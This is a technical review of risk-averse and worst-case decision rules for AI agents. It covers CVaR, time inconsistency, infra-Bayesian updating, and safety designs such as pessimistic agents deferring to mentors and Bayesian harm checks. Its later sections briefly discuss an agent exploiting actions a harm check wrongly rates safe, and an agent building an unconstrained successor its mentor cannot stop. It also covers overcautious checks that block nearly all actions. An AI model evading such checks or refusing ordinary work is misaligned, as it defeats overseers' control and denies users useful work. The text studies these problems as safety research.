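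Suppose the factory agent's structured models are the failure rates in the 95% credible interval, and θ is $500. After 400 trials, acting is worth $0.74 instead of $1.64. If the agent then learned for certain that the rate on ordinary days was 5%, the interval would shrink to a point, but the belt would stay the same width. Acting would be worth $3.89, still less than $4.50. With θ fixed, the agent's fear of misspecification therefore never fades, just like caution about chance.

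Van Oosten and Wang protect against misspecification with a ball of fixed radius around each model. They show that if the radius is at least the relative entropy between the truth and the closest model, the agent will not underestimate its risk in the long run. For the factory, the ball around 5% must reach 9.5%, which takes a radius of 0.017. But a radius of 0.0143 is enough to reach the break-even rate of 9.1%. So an agent with enough protection against hard days would always defer, even if there were no hard days, and it would then give up $4.50 each time.

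An agent may fear one kind of error more than the other. Maselli (2025), in *Misspecification Averse Preferences*, supposes that someone tells the agent which of its models fits best. Any distrust that remains is fear of misspecification, while reluctance to bet before learning the best model is aversion to ambiguity. Maselli shows how to compare two people on either attitude without assuming anything about the other attitude. The worst-case rule of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describes an agent with the greatest possible aversion to ambiguity. At the other extreme, the agent averages over its models after allowing for error in each.

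Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* studies an agent that averages over its models in this way but adjusts its fear according to how well they explain the past. Its fear is proportional to the log-likelihood ratio between the best explanation from a much wider set of distributions and its own best model, divided by the number of observations. As observations accumulate, the fear approaches zero if one of the models is right, but some remains if none is.

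Lanzani proves that, with a suitable constant of proportionality, an agent using this rule earns in the long run at least about as much as it could guarantee against every possible outcome. When its models are nearly right, it also loses almost nothing compared with an ordinary Bayesian. Rules that react much more strongly or much more weakly to poor fit lack one of these properties in some problems. If the agent's behaviour settles down while its models remain wrong, an agent that reacts too weakly ends up as an ordinary Bayesian with a wrong model, and one that reacts too strongly ends up considering the worst case over everything its models do not rule out.

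However, behaviour may not settle down. Lanzani describes a central bank whose models explain the economy well under a conservative policy. The good fit makes the bank less fearful, so it tries a more aggressive policy, under which its models explain the economy badly. The bank becomes fearful again and returns to the conservative policy.

The rule would help the factory agent if its records included some hard days. Suppose 40 of the 400 trials fell on hard days and 20 of those failed, while 18 of the other 360 failed. Separate failure rates for the two kinds of day fit these records better than a single rate of 9.5%, by about 0.066 per trial in log-likelihood. More trials of the same kind would not shrink this gap, so the agent's caution would not shrink either. But if all the trials took place on ordinary days, a constant rate of 5% would fit them well, and the caution would fade as it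 would if hard days did not exist. The designer would then have to add hard days to the model by hand, guessing how common they are and how often the process fails on them.

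## What does the adversary do when the agent acts over many steps?

The factory agent in the previous section applied conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level 0.5 to the outcomes of a process, and it kept refusing to run the process even when it knew the failure rate was 5%. Each run earns $10 or loses $100, and the agent valued a run at −$1. Now suppose it has to decide about 100 runs at once. If it adds up the payoffs first and applies CVaR to the total, the worst half of cases average about 6.7 failures, so it values the batch at about $262 and accepts. If it applies CVaR to each run and adds up the results, it values the batch at −$100 and refuses.

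Researchers call risk static when the agent measures it once, on the total payoff, and nested when the agent measures it again at every step. The static agent accepts the batch because good and bad luck partly cancel over many runs. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, similarly argues that when an agent will carry out the same policy many times, it is natural to be neutral about chance and cautious only about which model is right.

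### One budget for the whole path

The standard model of an agent acting over many steps is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action and receives a payoff. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A path is the sequence of states the agent passes through.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, worked out what the adversary behind static CVaR does in such a process. At step t it multiplies the probability of the next state by a ratio δₜ. The probability of a whole path is the product of its step probabilities, so the adversary multiplies that by δ₁δ₂⋯δ_T. CVaR at level α lets it multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α, and an outcome is now a whole path. The value of a policy is therefore

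V = min E_Q[total payoff], where δ₁δ₂⋯δ_T ≤ 1/α on every path.

The adversary must spread a single budget of 1/α over the path, so, as Chow and colleagues put it, "the worst cannot happen at each time".

Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a fair coin lands badly ten times in a row. The true chance is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. At level 0.5 the budget is 2, so the adversary can at most double this chance, to about 0.2%. It could use the whole budget on the first flip, making it certain to land badly and leaving the other nine fair. Or it could raise the chance of each bad flip in the sequence from 50% to 53.6%.

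### A fresh budget at every step

A nested agent works backwards from the last flip, valuing each flip by CVaR and treating that value as the payoff of the flip before. Its adversary gets a new budget of 2 at every flip, which is enough to make a fair coin certain to land badly. The ten budgets multiply to 1,024, so the catastrophe becomes certain. If the catastrophe costs $1,000, a risk-neutral agent would pay $0.98 to avoid it, the static agent $1.95 and the nested agent the full $1,000.

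Setting a milder level at each step doesn't solve the problem. If the designer sets it to 0.933, the ten budgets multiply to 2, and the catastrophe gets the same 0.2% probability as under static CVaR. But if the loss depends only on the last flip, the nested adversary can raise its probability from 50% to only 53.6%, while the static adversary can use its whole budget on that flip and make the loss certain. The nested agent's caution therefore depends on how many steps the danger is spread over, which the designer often doesn't know in advance.

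### Changing plans midway

Static CVaR has a different problem when the agent can reconsider. Suppose a fair coin pays nothing on heads. On tails, the agent chooses between a sure $40 and a second fair toss that pays $100 or $20. The agent uses CVaR at level 0.75, so it averages over the worst three quarters of cases.

Before the first toss, the plan to take the $40 is worth (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 40)/0.75 = $13.33, and the plan to gamble is worth (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 20)/0.75 = $6.67, so the agent plans to take the $40. Then the coin lands tails, and the agent applies the same measure to the remaining outcomes. The gamble is now worth (0.5 × 20 + 0.25 × 100)/0.75 = $46.67, so the agent gambles after all. Its preferences are time-inconsistent because they change even though the plan already allowed for tails. If the agent foresaw the switch, it would pay up to $6.67 before the toss to have the gamble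 removed.

The agent switches because starting afresh after tails reduces the adversary's budget, the largest factor by which it can multiply a path's probability. The budget starts at 4/3. Against the plan to gamble, the adversary raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3, which uses up the budget on that path. The probability of tails falls to 1/3, which is 2/3 of its original value, so the adversary can still multiply by 2 on the tails path (2/3 × 2 = 4/3) and make the $20 certain. When the agent starts afresh after tails, the budget is 4/3 instead of 2. The adversary can then raise the chance of $20 only from 1/2 to 2/3, and the gamble looks attractive again. To stay with its original objective, the agent would have to use level 0.5 after tails.

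| Agent | Plan to take $40 | Plan to gamble | What it does after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $20.00 | $30.00 | gambles |
| Static CVaR, keeps to its plan | $13.33 | $6.67 | takes $40 |
| Static CVaR, starts afresh after tails | $13.33 | $6.67 | gambles |
| Nested CVaR | $13.33 | $15.56 | gambles |

The nested agent is consistent because it intends to gamble from the start. Chow and colleagues describe nested risk as very conservative, and it was in the ten-flip example. In this example, though, the nested agent is bolder than the static one because it values the plan to gamble at more than twice the plan's static CVaR.

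In the factory, inconsistency can stop the agent from starting a batch of 100 runs that it would accept as a whole. Under static CVaR at level 0.5, the agent accepts a batch of 17 or more runs and rejects any smaller one. So an agent that reconsiders after every run will want to stop when 16 are left. If it foresees this, it knows that with 17 left it would do only one more run, which is worth −$1, so it would stop there too. The same reasoning applies with 18 left, and so on back to the full 100.

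Entropic risk avoids the conflict, because averaging exp(−λX) over whole paths gives the same result as averaging it over the later steps and then over the first. If later payoffs aren't discounted, the static and nested entropic values are equal. The adversary's penalty adds up step by step, so restarting the evaluation partway along a path doesn't change the penalty for its next move.

### Refusing free information

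An ambiguity-averse agent may prefer not to learn something, even for free, if learning it would change its mind. In 2009 the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein raised this as an objection to theories of ambiguity aversion. An ordinary Bayesian never has a reason to refuse free information, because it can always ignore what it learns.

For example, suppose the earlier event E has a chance between 40% and 60%, and a ticket becomes a $100 bet on E if a fair coin lands heads and a $100 bet against E if it lands tails. The coin hedges the uncertainty about E, so a maxmin agent values the ticket at $50 and prefers it to a sure $45. If the agent hears how the coin landed before it chooses, the ticket is a single bet that it values at $40, so it takes the $45 whether the coin landed heads or tails. It would therefore pay up to $5 not to hear the result.

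The objection also applies to agents that know all the odds. The static CVaR agent would rather choose between the $40 and the gamble before hearing how the first coin landed, because it would then make the choice it prefers from the start.

Siniscalchi replied that such behaviour reflects trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. In the ticket example, the agent wants to use the coin as a hedge, keep to its plans, and ignore outcomes that can no longer happen, but it can't do all three. The refusal is reasonable for an agent that knows it will abandon a good plan and has no other way to stop itself. It is harder to defend in an artificial agent, because the designer can choose which of the three to give up.

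### Committing to a target

One option is for the agent to commit to its plan. CVaR makes this fairly easy because the agent can use the best threshold t in the CVaR formula as a target. In the example, that threshold is $40. After tails, an agent that remembers this target compares each choice's expected shortfall from it. The sure $40 has no shortfall, while the gamble falls $20 short half the time, for an expected shortfall of $10. So the agent takes the $40, as planned. It is consistent because, with the target fixed, it is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser whose utility stops rising at $40.

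Over many steps, the agent also has to keep a running total, since its best action depends on how much it still needs to reach the target. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott proposed this method in 2011. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses it to plan with payoffs learned from people's judgements, subtracting each payoff from the target as it arrives. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) states that most methods for static CVaR still search only among policies that depend only on the current state, which is not enough in general. But *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) proves that the agent needs no running total if its only decision is when to stop and its payoff depends only on the state and time at which it stops.

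Chow and colleagues had proposed tracking the adversary's remaining budget instead. This is convenient because the corresponding risk level always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a running total can be any number. Many researchers adopted this method, but Hau, Delage and colleagues showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the method can give the wrong answer no matter how finely it divides the risk levels.

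In the counterexample, the agent is equally likely to arrive in either of two states. In one it gets 10, and in the other it chooses between getting 0 and taking a gamble with a 40% chance of losing 50 and a 60% chance of winning 100. At level 0.5, the plan to take 0 is worth 0 and the plan to gamble is worth −14, so the best achievable value is 0, but the method gives 4.

The error arises because the method lets the agent choose its action after seeing how much of the budget the adversary used to bring it to the state with the choice, whereas static CVaR requires the agent to fix its plan first. Under the method, if the adversary made that state certain, it would have no budget left to distort the gamble, and the agent would gamble for an average of 40. The adversary therefore gives the state a probability of only 60%. Under static CVaR, once the agent has planned to take 0, the adversary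 can make that state certain without the agent switching to the gamble. At 60%, the method rates the gamble and the 0 as equally good, so it may recommend the plan whose true value is −14.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, prove that such errors are always optimistic, which is worrying in a method meant for safety. The calculation is still correct for a fixed policy that doesn't depend on the risk level. They also show why a single policy can't be optimal for every starting risk level. In a variant of the counterexample, agents that start at levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state at level 0.5, but each needs a different action there. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each starting level.

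### Rectangular sets

Another way to make the agent consistent is to make its ambiguity set rectangular, which means that the adversary's choice in one state at one time doesn't limit its choices in other states or at other times. The agent can then find the worst case by working backwards one step at a time, and it never has a reason to revise its plan. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced the term in 2003, in a theory of maxmin agents that update every belief in the set by Bayes' rule. Nested CVaR has a rectangular set, which is why its adversary gets a new budget at every step.

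In the ticket example, a rectangular set must include the belief that E has a 40% chance after heads and a 60% chance after tails. The ticket is then worth $40 from the start, so the agent plans to take the $45, does so, and has no reason to avoid hearing about the coin. This answers Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objection, but the agent gives up the hedge, at a cost of $5.

The order of events matters here, as it did with the earlier hedges. The same ticket is worth $50 if the agent will learn about E before the coin lands, so a designer has to know what the agent will observe, and when, before writing down the set.

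Rectangular sets can also prevent the agent from learning. Suppose a bent coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time. The agent holds two bets, one that pays $100 if the first toss is heads and one that pays $100 if the second is tails. If the coin's bias is fixed, the bets are worth $100 together. If the adversary can pick a new bias within that range for each toss, they are worth $80, and the agent can learn nothing about the next toss from a thousand earlier ones.

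Engineers often accept these drawbacks because the alternative is hard to compute. In robust Markov decision processes, the agent maximises its expected payoff under the worst transition probabilities in a set. Ni and Lai (2024), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, note that if the set isn't rectangular, even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard in general, so a method that is fast on every large problem is unlikely to exist. Chow and colleagues cite work by Shie Mannor and others showing that an intermediate case, in which the adversary can deviate only a limited number of times along a path, is still tractable.

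### Remembering what can no longer happen

Infra-Bayesianism keeps both the hedge and the plan. Its update makes the agent remember what each belief predicted for the outcomes that didn't happen. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a compact version. Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and it values a payoff function f at

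λE_μ[f] + b.

When the agent observes an event L, the update leaves out the outcomes that L excludes, without rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. It adds the expected payoff from the excluded outcomes to the offset:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)),

where L is 1 on outcomes consistent with the observation and 0 elsewhere, and g is the payoff the agent expected to get on each outcome under its plan. A final step rescales the whole set at once, which doesn't affect how it ranks actions. If the set contains only one ordinary belief, the result is Bayes' rule.

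In the ticket example, the coin lands heads, and the agent can keep the ticket or swap it for $45. It had planned to keep the ticket after tails too, so the offset is half the value of a $100 bet against E.

| Chance of E | Offset from tails | Keep the ticket | Take the $45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $30 | $20 + $30 = $50 | $22.50 + $30 = $52.50 |
| 60% | $20 | $30 + $20 = $50 | $22.50 + $20 = $42.50 |
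| Worst case | | $50 | $42.50 |

The agent keeps the ticket, as planned, so hearing about the coin no longer does any harm and the agent has no reason to refuse the information. Without the offsets, the worst cases would be $20 for keeping the ticket and $22.50 for swapping it, and the agent would switch.

The update also keeps the CVaR agent to its plan. Heads paid nothing in that example, so the offset is zero, and the result comes from leaving the probabilities unscaled. Every belief in the set gives tails a total weight of at least 1/3, and the adversary can put exactly 1/3 on the $20 payoff and none on the $100. The $40 is then worth $13.33 and the gamble $6.67, the same as before the toss.

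In return, the agent's choice depends on things that can no longer happen. Someone who met it after the coin landed heads would see it turn down $45 for a bet that it would value at only $40 if offered the bet afresh. The agent also has to know what it would have done after tails, and what that would have paid under each belief. Aryal and colleagues reduce the work by storing only the corners of the set, since the update never creates new ones. (The next section describes their experiments.)

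### One budget for two kinds of doubt

So far, the agent has used one reference model of the process. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) considers an agent that starts with a prior over several models and updates it as it acts. In the paper's example, an automated taxi can learn during the day which roads are busy, but even then it can't predict every traffic light, because the lights are partly a matter of chance.

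They apply static CVaR to the total payoff and prove that the adversary shares its budget between the two kinds of doubt. It multiplies the prior probability of a model by a ratio δ and the transitions within that model by ratios ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on, where

δ × ξ₁ × ξ₂ × ⋯ × ξ_H ≤ 1/α

for every model and every path.

One in ten of the factory's days is hard, with a failure rate of 50% instead of 5%. At level 0.5, the adversary raises the overall failure rate for a single run from 9.5% to 19%, and it could divide its budget in different ways to do this. It could leave the chance of a hard day alone and double both failure rates, to 100% and 10%. Or it could double the chance of a hard day to 20%, keep the failure rate on hard days at 50% and raise the rate on ordinary days to 11.25%. Both give 19%, so we can't tell from the agent's price for the run whether it is being cautious about which type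 of day it will face or about whether the run will fail on a given type of day.

Rigter and colleagues looked for good policies by treating the problem as a game against this adversary. Their method beat the alternatives they tried on two test problems. But it extends Chow and colleagues' recursion, and Hau and colleagues list it among the methods wrongly claimed to find the best policy. Hau and colleagues' correction doesn't affect the result about the shared budget, because that result concerns a fixed policy.

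### Tying the set to the agent's uncertainty

An adversary with a fixed budget stays just as strong after the agent has learned about its environment. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) proposes limiting the adversary to a set of distributions that shrinks as the agent learns. The agent assigns probabilities b to several possible types of environment and averages their predictions. The adversary may choose any distribution within a Wasserstein distance of βH(b) from that average, where H(b) = −Σ b ln b is the entropy of the agent's belief and β is a constant. The entropy is highest when all types seem equally likely and zero when the agent is certain of the type.

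The agent's value is provably never below that of an agent whose set stays at its largest size, and never above what it could expect if someone told it the type. As the agent learns the type, its value approaches the best possible for that type. This requires the true type to be on the agent's list and the agent to keep getting evidence that distinguishes the types.

In their worked example, an agent has to cross a bridge. Crawling has a penalty of 20 and always reaches the goal, which is worth 100. Sprinting has a penalty of only 1, but the agent falls and loses 1,000 if conditions are hostile. The distance between reaching the goal and falling is one unit, and β is 1. The agent crawls until it is 98.3% confident that conditions are benign, and then sprints.

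An agent with no adversary would do the same. If the chance of benign conditions is c, sprinting is worth 1,100c − 1,001 on average and crawling is worth 80, so sprinting is better once c exceeds 1,081/1,100, or 98.3%. The adversary doesn't change this threshold because it can add the same chance of falling to both actions, even though crawling never leads to a fall under either type. Ganguly and Křetínský acknowledge that β doesn't affect the threshold in such a symmetric case. If the adversary could add falls only to sprinting, the agent wouldn't sprint until it was about 99.8% confident that conditions were benign. In this example, the agent's valuations become less pessimistic as it learns, but the adversary doesn't make it act more cautiously.

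Whether the adversary grows stronger or weaker as the agent learns also depends on how we measure its strength. When the agent is 95% confident, the adversary raises the chance of falling in a sprint from 5% to about 25%. At 99% confidence, it raises the chance from 1% to 6.6%. The added probability shrinks, but the multiplier grows from 5 to 6.6. CVaR measures strength by the multiplier, so by that measure this agent becomes more averse to the remaining danger as it learns.

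Entropy is also a doubtful guide to how cautious an agent should be, because it ignores the stakes. An agent that can't tell two harmless types apart gets the same set as one that can't tell a harmless type from a deadly one. If the designer splits one type into two nearly identical ones, the entropy rises and the agent becomes more cautious for no good reason. And if the agent is certain of the wrong type, its entropy is zero and it has no protection, like the factory agent that had seen only ordinary days. As a partial remedy, Ganguly's *Geometry-Aware, Adaptive Risk for Agents* suggests relaxing the set again when the agent detects that its environment is changing.

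In that abstract, Ganguly also warns against hedging when the uncertainty comes from another learning agent. The payoff from cooperation often varies more than the payoff from defection, because it depends on what the partner does. An agent that guards against bad payoffs is therefore more likely to defect, and Ganguly reports that this makes cooperation unstable in more cases than risk-neutral learning does.

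## What has been proved and tested about agents built on worst-case beliefs?

Since 2020, researchers have designed several artificial agents that plan for bad possibilities, and have proved what some of them will avoid. Most of the proofs concern idealised agents that no computer could run, and the experiments use toy problems. The designs protect against different mistakes, so a guarantee for one doesn't carry over to another.

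### A worst case over the most probable models

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an agent meant to avoid disasters its designers had not thought to list. The agent starts with a set of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards (between 0 and 1) that will follow any sequence of actions. It gives each model a prior probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

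To choose an action, the agent sorts the models from most to least probable. It takes models from the top of the list until they hold more than a share β of the total probability, and ignores the rest. It then follows the policy π with the best worst case over this set:

max over π of min over ν in the set of V_ν(π),

where V_ν(π) is the expected discounted reward of π if model ν is true. The adversary may choose any model in the set, but it can't change the probabilities inside a model.

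This rule resembles conditional value at risk (CVaR) applied to models, but it has a sharp cut-off. Suppose the factory agent from earlier sections, which earns $10 if a process succeeds and loses $100 if it fails, considers only three models, with failure rates of 5%, 8% and 50%. The agent gives the 8% model a probability of 7% throughout. The table shows what running the process is worth as the 50% model becomes less probable.

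| Probability of the 50% model | Worst case, β = 0.98 | CVaR over models, level 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −$45.00 | −$45.00 |
| 1% | $1.20 | −$21.90 |
| 0.1% | $1.20 | −$1.11 |
| 0% | $1.20 | $1.20 |

Under Cohen and Hutter's rule, the agent treats the 50% model as certain while it is in the set and as impossible once it drops out. CVaR's adversary can multiply a model's probability by at most 50, so the model's influence fades gradually.

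### The theorem on unprecedented events

Let E be something the agent could cause by an action, such as a chemical leak, and suppose it has never happened. Let μ be the true world-model. Cohen and Hutter consider a second model, μ_E, which makes the same predictions as μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

Until E happens, no observation can change the ratio of μ's probability to μ_E's. If μ_E is in the agent's set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will prefer any policy with a positive worst case. If no policy has one, the agent hands the decision to a mentor, either a human or a program that the designers trust. In both cases, the agent won't be the first to cause E.

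It remains to show that μ_E stays in the set. It must be there whenever its probability is above 1 − β. Misleading evidence can lower the probability of the true model, but only so far: the chance that it ever falls to 1/c of its prior value is at most 1/c. Combining these facts gives

P(the agent is ever the first to cause E) ≤ (1 − β)/w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the prior probability of μ_E. The designers don't need to describe E, or even be able to recognise it. They only need the agent's collection of models to be rich enough to contain μ_E.

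The bound can require extreme pessimism. If μ_E has a prior probability of one in a million, limiting the risk to 1% requires β = 0.99999999. With β at 0.95, the bound is useless unless μ_E starts with a probability above 5%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the agent starts with a high probability on μ. This helps, but it can't change how probable μ_E is relative to μ. If μ_E is a thousand times less probable than μ, limiting the risk to 1% still requires 1 − β to be no more than about one in 100,000.

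The proof also works without the sharp cut-off. An agent that used CVaR over models at level 1 − β and deferred to the mentor under the same condition would have the same protection. When μ_E has a probability above 1 − β, the CVaR adversary can put all its weight on μ_E, which again makes any action that causes E worth zero.

The true model must be in the collection, however, because the proof constructs μ_E from it. Cohen and Hutter can make this a mild assumption by including every world-model a computer could simulate, but then nobody can compute the agent's beliefs. A small collection makes the agent practical but is unlikely to contain an exact model of even a factory.

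### Exploration and the mentor

A pessimistic agent may never learn that its fears are wrong. Suppose one machine reliably earns $5 an hour, and an untried machine might earn $20 or lose $50. An agent that plans for the loss won't try the new machine, so it won't find out what the machine earns. But forcing the agent to explore is dangerous. Ebtekar and Cohen cite a proof that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

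Cohen and Hutter have the mentor explore on the agent's behalf. At each step, the agent draws one world-model at random from its beliefs, and one guess about how the mentor behaves. It calculates how well that mentor would do in that world, and defers to the mentor if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the mentor's value is 0.8, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, and the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers with a probability of 15%.

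They prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least about as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent doesn't simply copy the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads pays 1 and tails pays ½. Whatever the value of β, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

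These results don't establish how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor, which matters because extreme pessimism has performed poorly. Cohen and Hutter report that Chris Gaskett found in 2003 that planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good. Gaskett also tested a milder rule, which assumes that at each future step the worst action has some chance of being taken instead of the best. To limit the pessimism, Cohen and Hutter leave out the least probable models. They expect a 99% pessimistic agent to do somewhat better than a human mentor, because people often miss patterns that the evidence makes 99% certain, but their argument is informal.

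### Models in which nothing helps

A worst-case agent also needs a way to handle models that predict the worst outcome whatever it does. If Cohen and Hutter's set contains a model that predicts zero reward for every policy, all policies tie at zero, and the agent defers to its mentor. They assume the true rewards never fall below some small positive amount, so the agent's experience is evidence against such models, and these ties happen only finitely many times.

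People discussing infra-Bayesianism considered a similar case, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines while a meteor might hit at any moment. One of the theory's developers replied that a hypothesis in which the agent is doomed whatever it does has no effect on its choice. An infra-Bayesian agent can use the worst case within each hypothesis but still average across hypotheses with ordinary probabilities. If every action scores the same under the meteor hypothesis, that hypothesis adds the same amount to each action's average and can't change which action is best.

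A critic objected that some actions would score slightly better than others even if the meteor were coming, so an agent that took the worst case over both possibilities would spend its time on "tearful goodbyes". Suppose playing the machines is worth 10 without a meteor and −1,000 with one, while saying goodbye is worth 0 and −999. An agent following the worst-case rule says goodbye, because −999 is better than −1,000. But if the agent gives the meteor a probability of 5% and compares averages, it plays, because the advantage of playing without a meteor adds 9.5 to the average, while the advantage of saying goodbye with one adds only 0.05.

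The developer agreed with the critic about an agent that doesn't assign the meteor a probability, but not about one with a prior. By this reasoning, Cohen and Hutter's agent is vulnerable to the objection, because it doesn't average over the models in its set. A single model of a nearly hopeless world that stays probable enough to remain in the set could determine everything the agent does.

### Golden Handcuffs: one belief with a very low reward

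In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) produce similar caution without taking a worst case. Their agent has a single Bayesian belief that averages over every environment a computer program could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones. The true rewards are always between 0 and 1, but the belief allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number the designer chooses.

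After enough good experience, the agent expects good rewards to continue as long as it stays in familiar situations. In a new situation, it can't rule out that something will trigger −L, and it has little to gain from taking that risk because its rewards are already near the top of the range it considers possible.

The agent normally takes the action with the highest expected value. If even the best available value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action instead. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability p that it will receive −L at every step from now on. Its expected value is then at most

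1 − (L + 1)p,

so the override is certain to apply once p reaches 2/(L + 1). For L = 1,000, that is about 0.2%. Raising L to a million lowers it to two in a million.

This is fixed pessimism, because the agent uses the same belief to value every plan. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the worst model can differ from plan to plan. Ebtekar and Cohen contrast their approach with taking the lowest expected utility over several priors. They also point out that the designer could get the same effect by letting the agent believe rewards can range from 0 to 1 and compressing the true rewards into the top of that range. With L = 999, the true rewards would run from 0.999 to 1. The agent would then be an ordinary Bayesian whose past rewards had all been close to the maximum.

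#### What Ebtekar and Cohen prove

The capability theorem compares the agent with the best of its mentors. At step t, the agent hands control to a randomly chosen mentor with probability t^(−1/3). Over the first T steps, the expected sum of the squared gaps between the best mentor's value and the agent's grows no faster than about T^(2/3) ln T. For any ε > 0, the expected number of steps at which the agent falls short by ε or more grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε), so the share of such steps shrinks towards zero when ε is small.

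That could take a very long time. Each random takeover lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward. With γ = 0.99, mentors are still in control about 70% of the time after a million steps and about 26% after a billion. With one mentor, L = 1,000 and a prior probability of 2^(−100) on the true environment, the bound on the squared gaps gives no useful guarantee until about 2 × 10²⁵ steps. The agent may do much better than the bound, but nobody has tested whether it does.

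The safety theorem depends on how simple an event is to describe. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant C, the same for every event, such that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the agent never causes E before a mentor has. The reason is that a simple event could easily be a trigger for −L in some simple environment, so the agent's belief gives that possibility enough weight to activate the override. Every extra bit in the description doubles the L required. An event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L above 10³⁰ even before we allow for C, and the bound on the agent's performance worsens roughly with the square of L.

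The result improves on Cohen and Hutter's in one way. Their bound depends on the prior probability of μ_E, which is low if either the event or the whole environment is complicated. The bound for the Golden Handcuffs agent depends on how complicated the event is, but not on how complicated the environment is.

A single action by a mentor doesn't necessarily permit the agent to repeat it. If L is much larger than the minimum for an event, the event has to happen many times before the agent will cause it. The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may refuse to produce a simple but valuable outcome that its mentors can't achieve. The guarantee depends on the mentors acting safely, in situations they may not have chosen. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent could also build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

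### Checking each proposed action for harm

A designer can leave the agent's goals unchanged and put the pessimism in a separate check on its actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. We know that one member is right, but not which one. An action is therefore safe enough if even the most alarmed member thinks it is.

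Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the check needs a rule for who sits on the committee. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior probability. A theory counts as plausible if it holds at least a share k of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. Suppose there are four theories:

| Theory's probability | Share of the total down to its rank | Chance of harm it predicts |
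|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 1% |
| 30% | 33% | 2% |
| 8% | 8.2% | 30% |
| 2% | 2% | 90% |

With k = 10%, only the top two theories count as plausible, and the check gives a 2% chance of harm. With k = 5%, the third theory also counts, and the chance rises to 30%. With k = 1%, it reaches 90%. An ordinary Bayesian average would give 5.4%, so a check with a high k can be less cautious than averaging.

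Let w* be the prior probability of the true theory, and let δ be the failure rate that the designer will accept. Bengio and colleagues prove that if k < δw*, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any plausible theory,

for every action at every time. The data can come from a changing environment, but the true theory must be among those considered. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a simpler check eventually works too. It finds the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, and uses that theory's prediction.

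#### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these checks on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, with unknown average payoffs. Each of the ten arms had ten features, each present or absent, and a hidden list determined which features added to an arm's payoff. If a payoff exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the agent had an incentive to pick the most dangerous arms. The agent had up to 25 turns in each of 10,000 episodes, and each check blocked any action whose estimated chance of causing an explosion was too high.

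The plausible-theory check blocked almost everything when k was near 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. With k near 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a check based on the ordinary Bayesian average. The simpler check, which assumes independent data, was about as restrictive as the plausible-theory check with a low k, even though the data here were not independent.

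The theorem is little help in choosing k for this problem. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee requires k to be below about 0.00005, and the check blocks nearly every action when k is that small. When k was large, the check usually underestimated the danger of the actions that matter most, those with a true 50% chance of an explosion.

The experiment shows that the worst-case check restrains the agent, but not that it balances safety and reward better than averaging does. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest a mentor as one possible remedy. They also ask how to keep the agent from finding actions that the check wrongly classifies as safe, since in practice a neural network would have to estimate the risks.

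### Testing infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent that uses the worst-case rule and the update described earlier, and tested it on three kinds of problem. To check the program, they ran the agent on four simple bandit problems with no ambiguity, where it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

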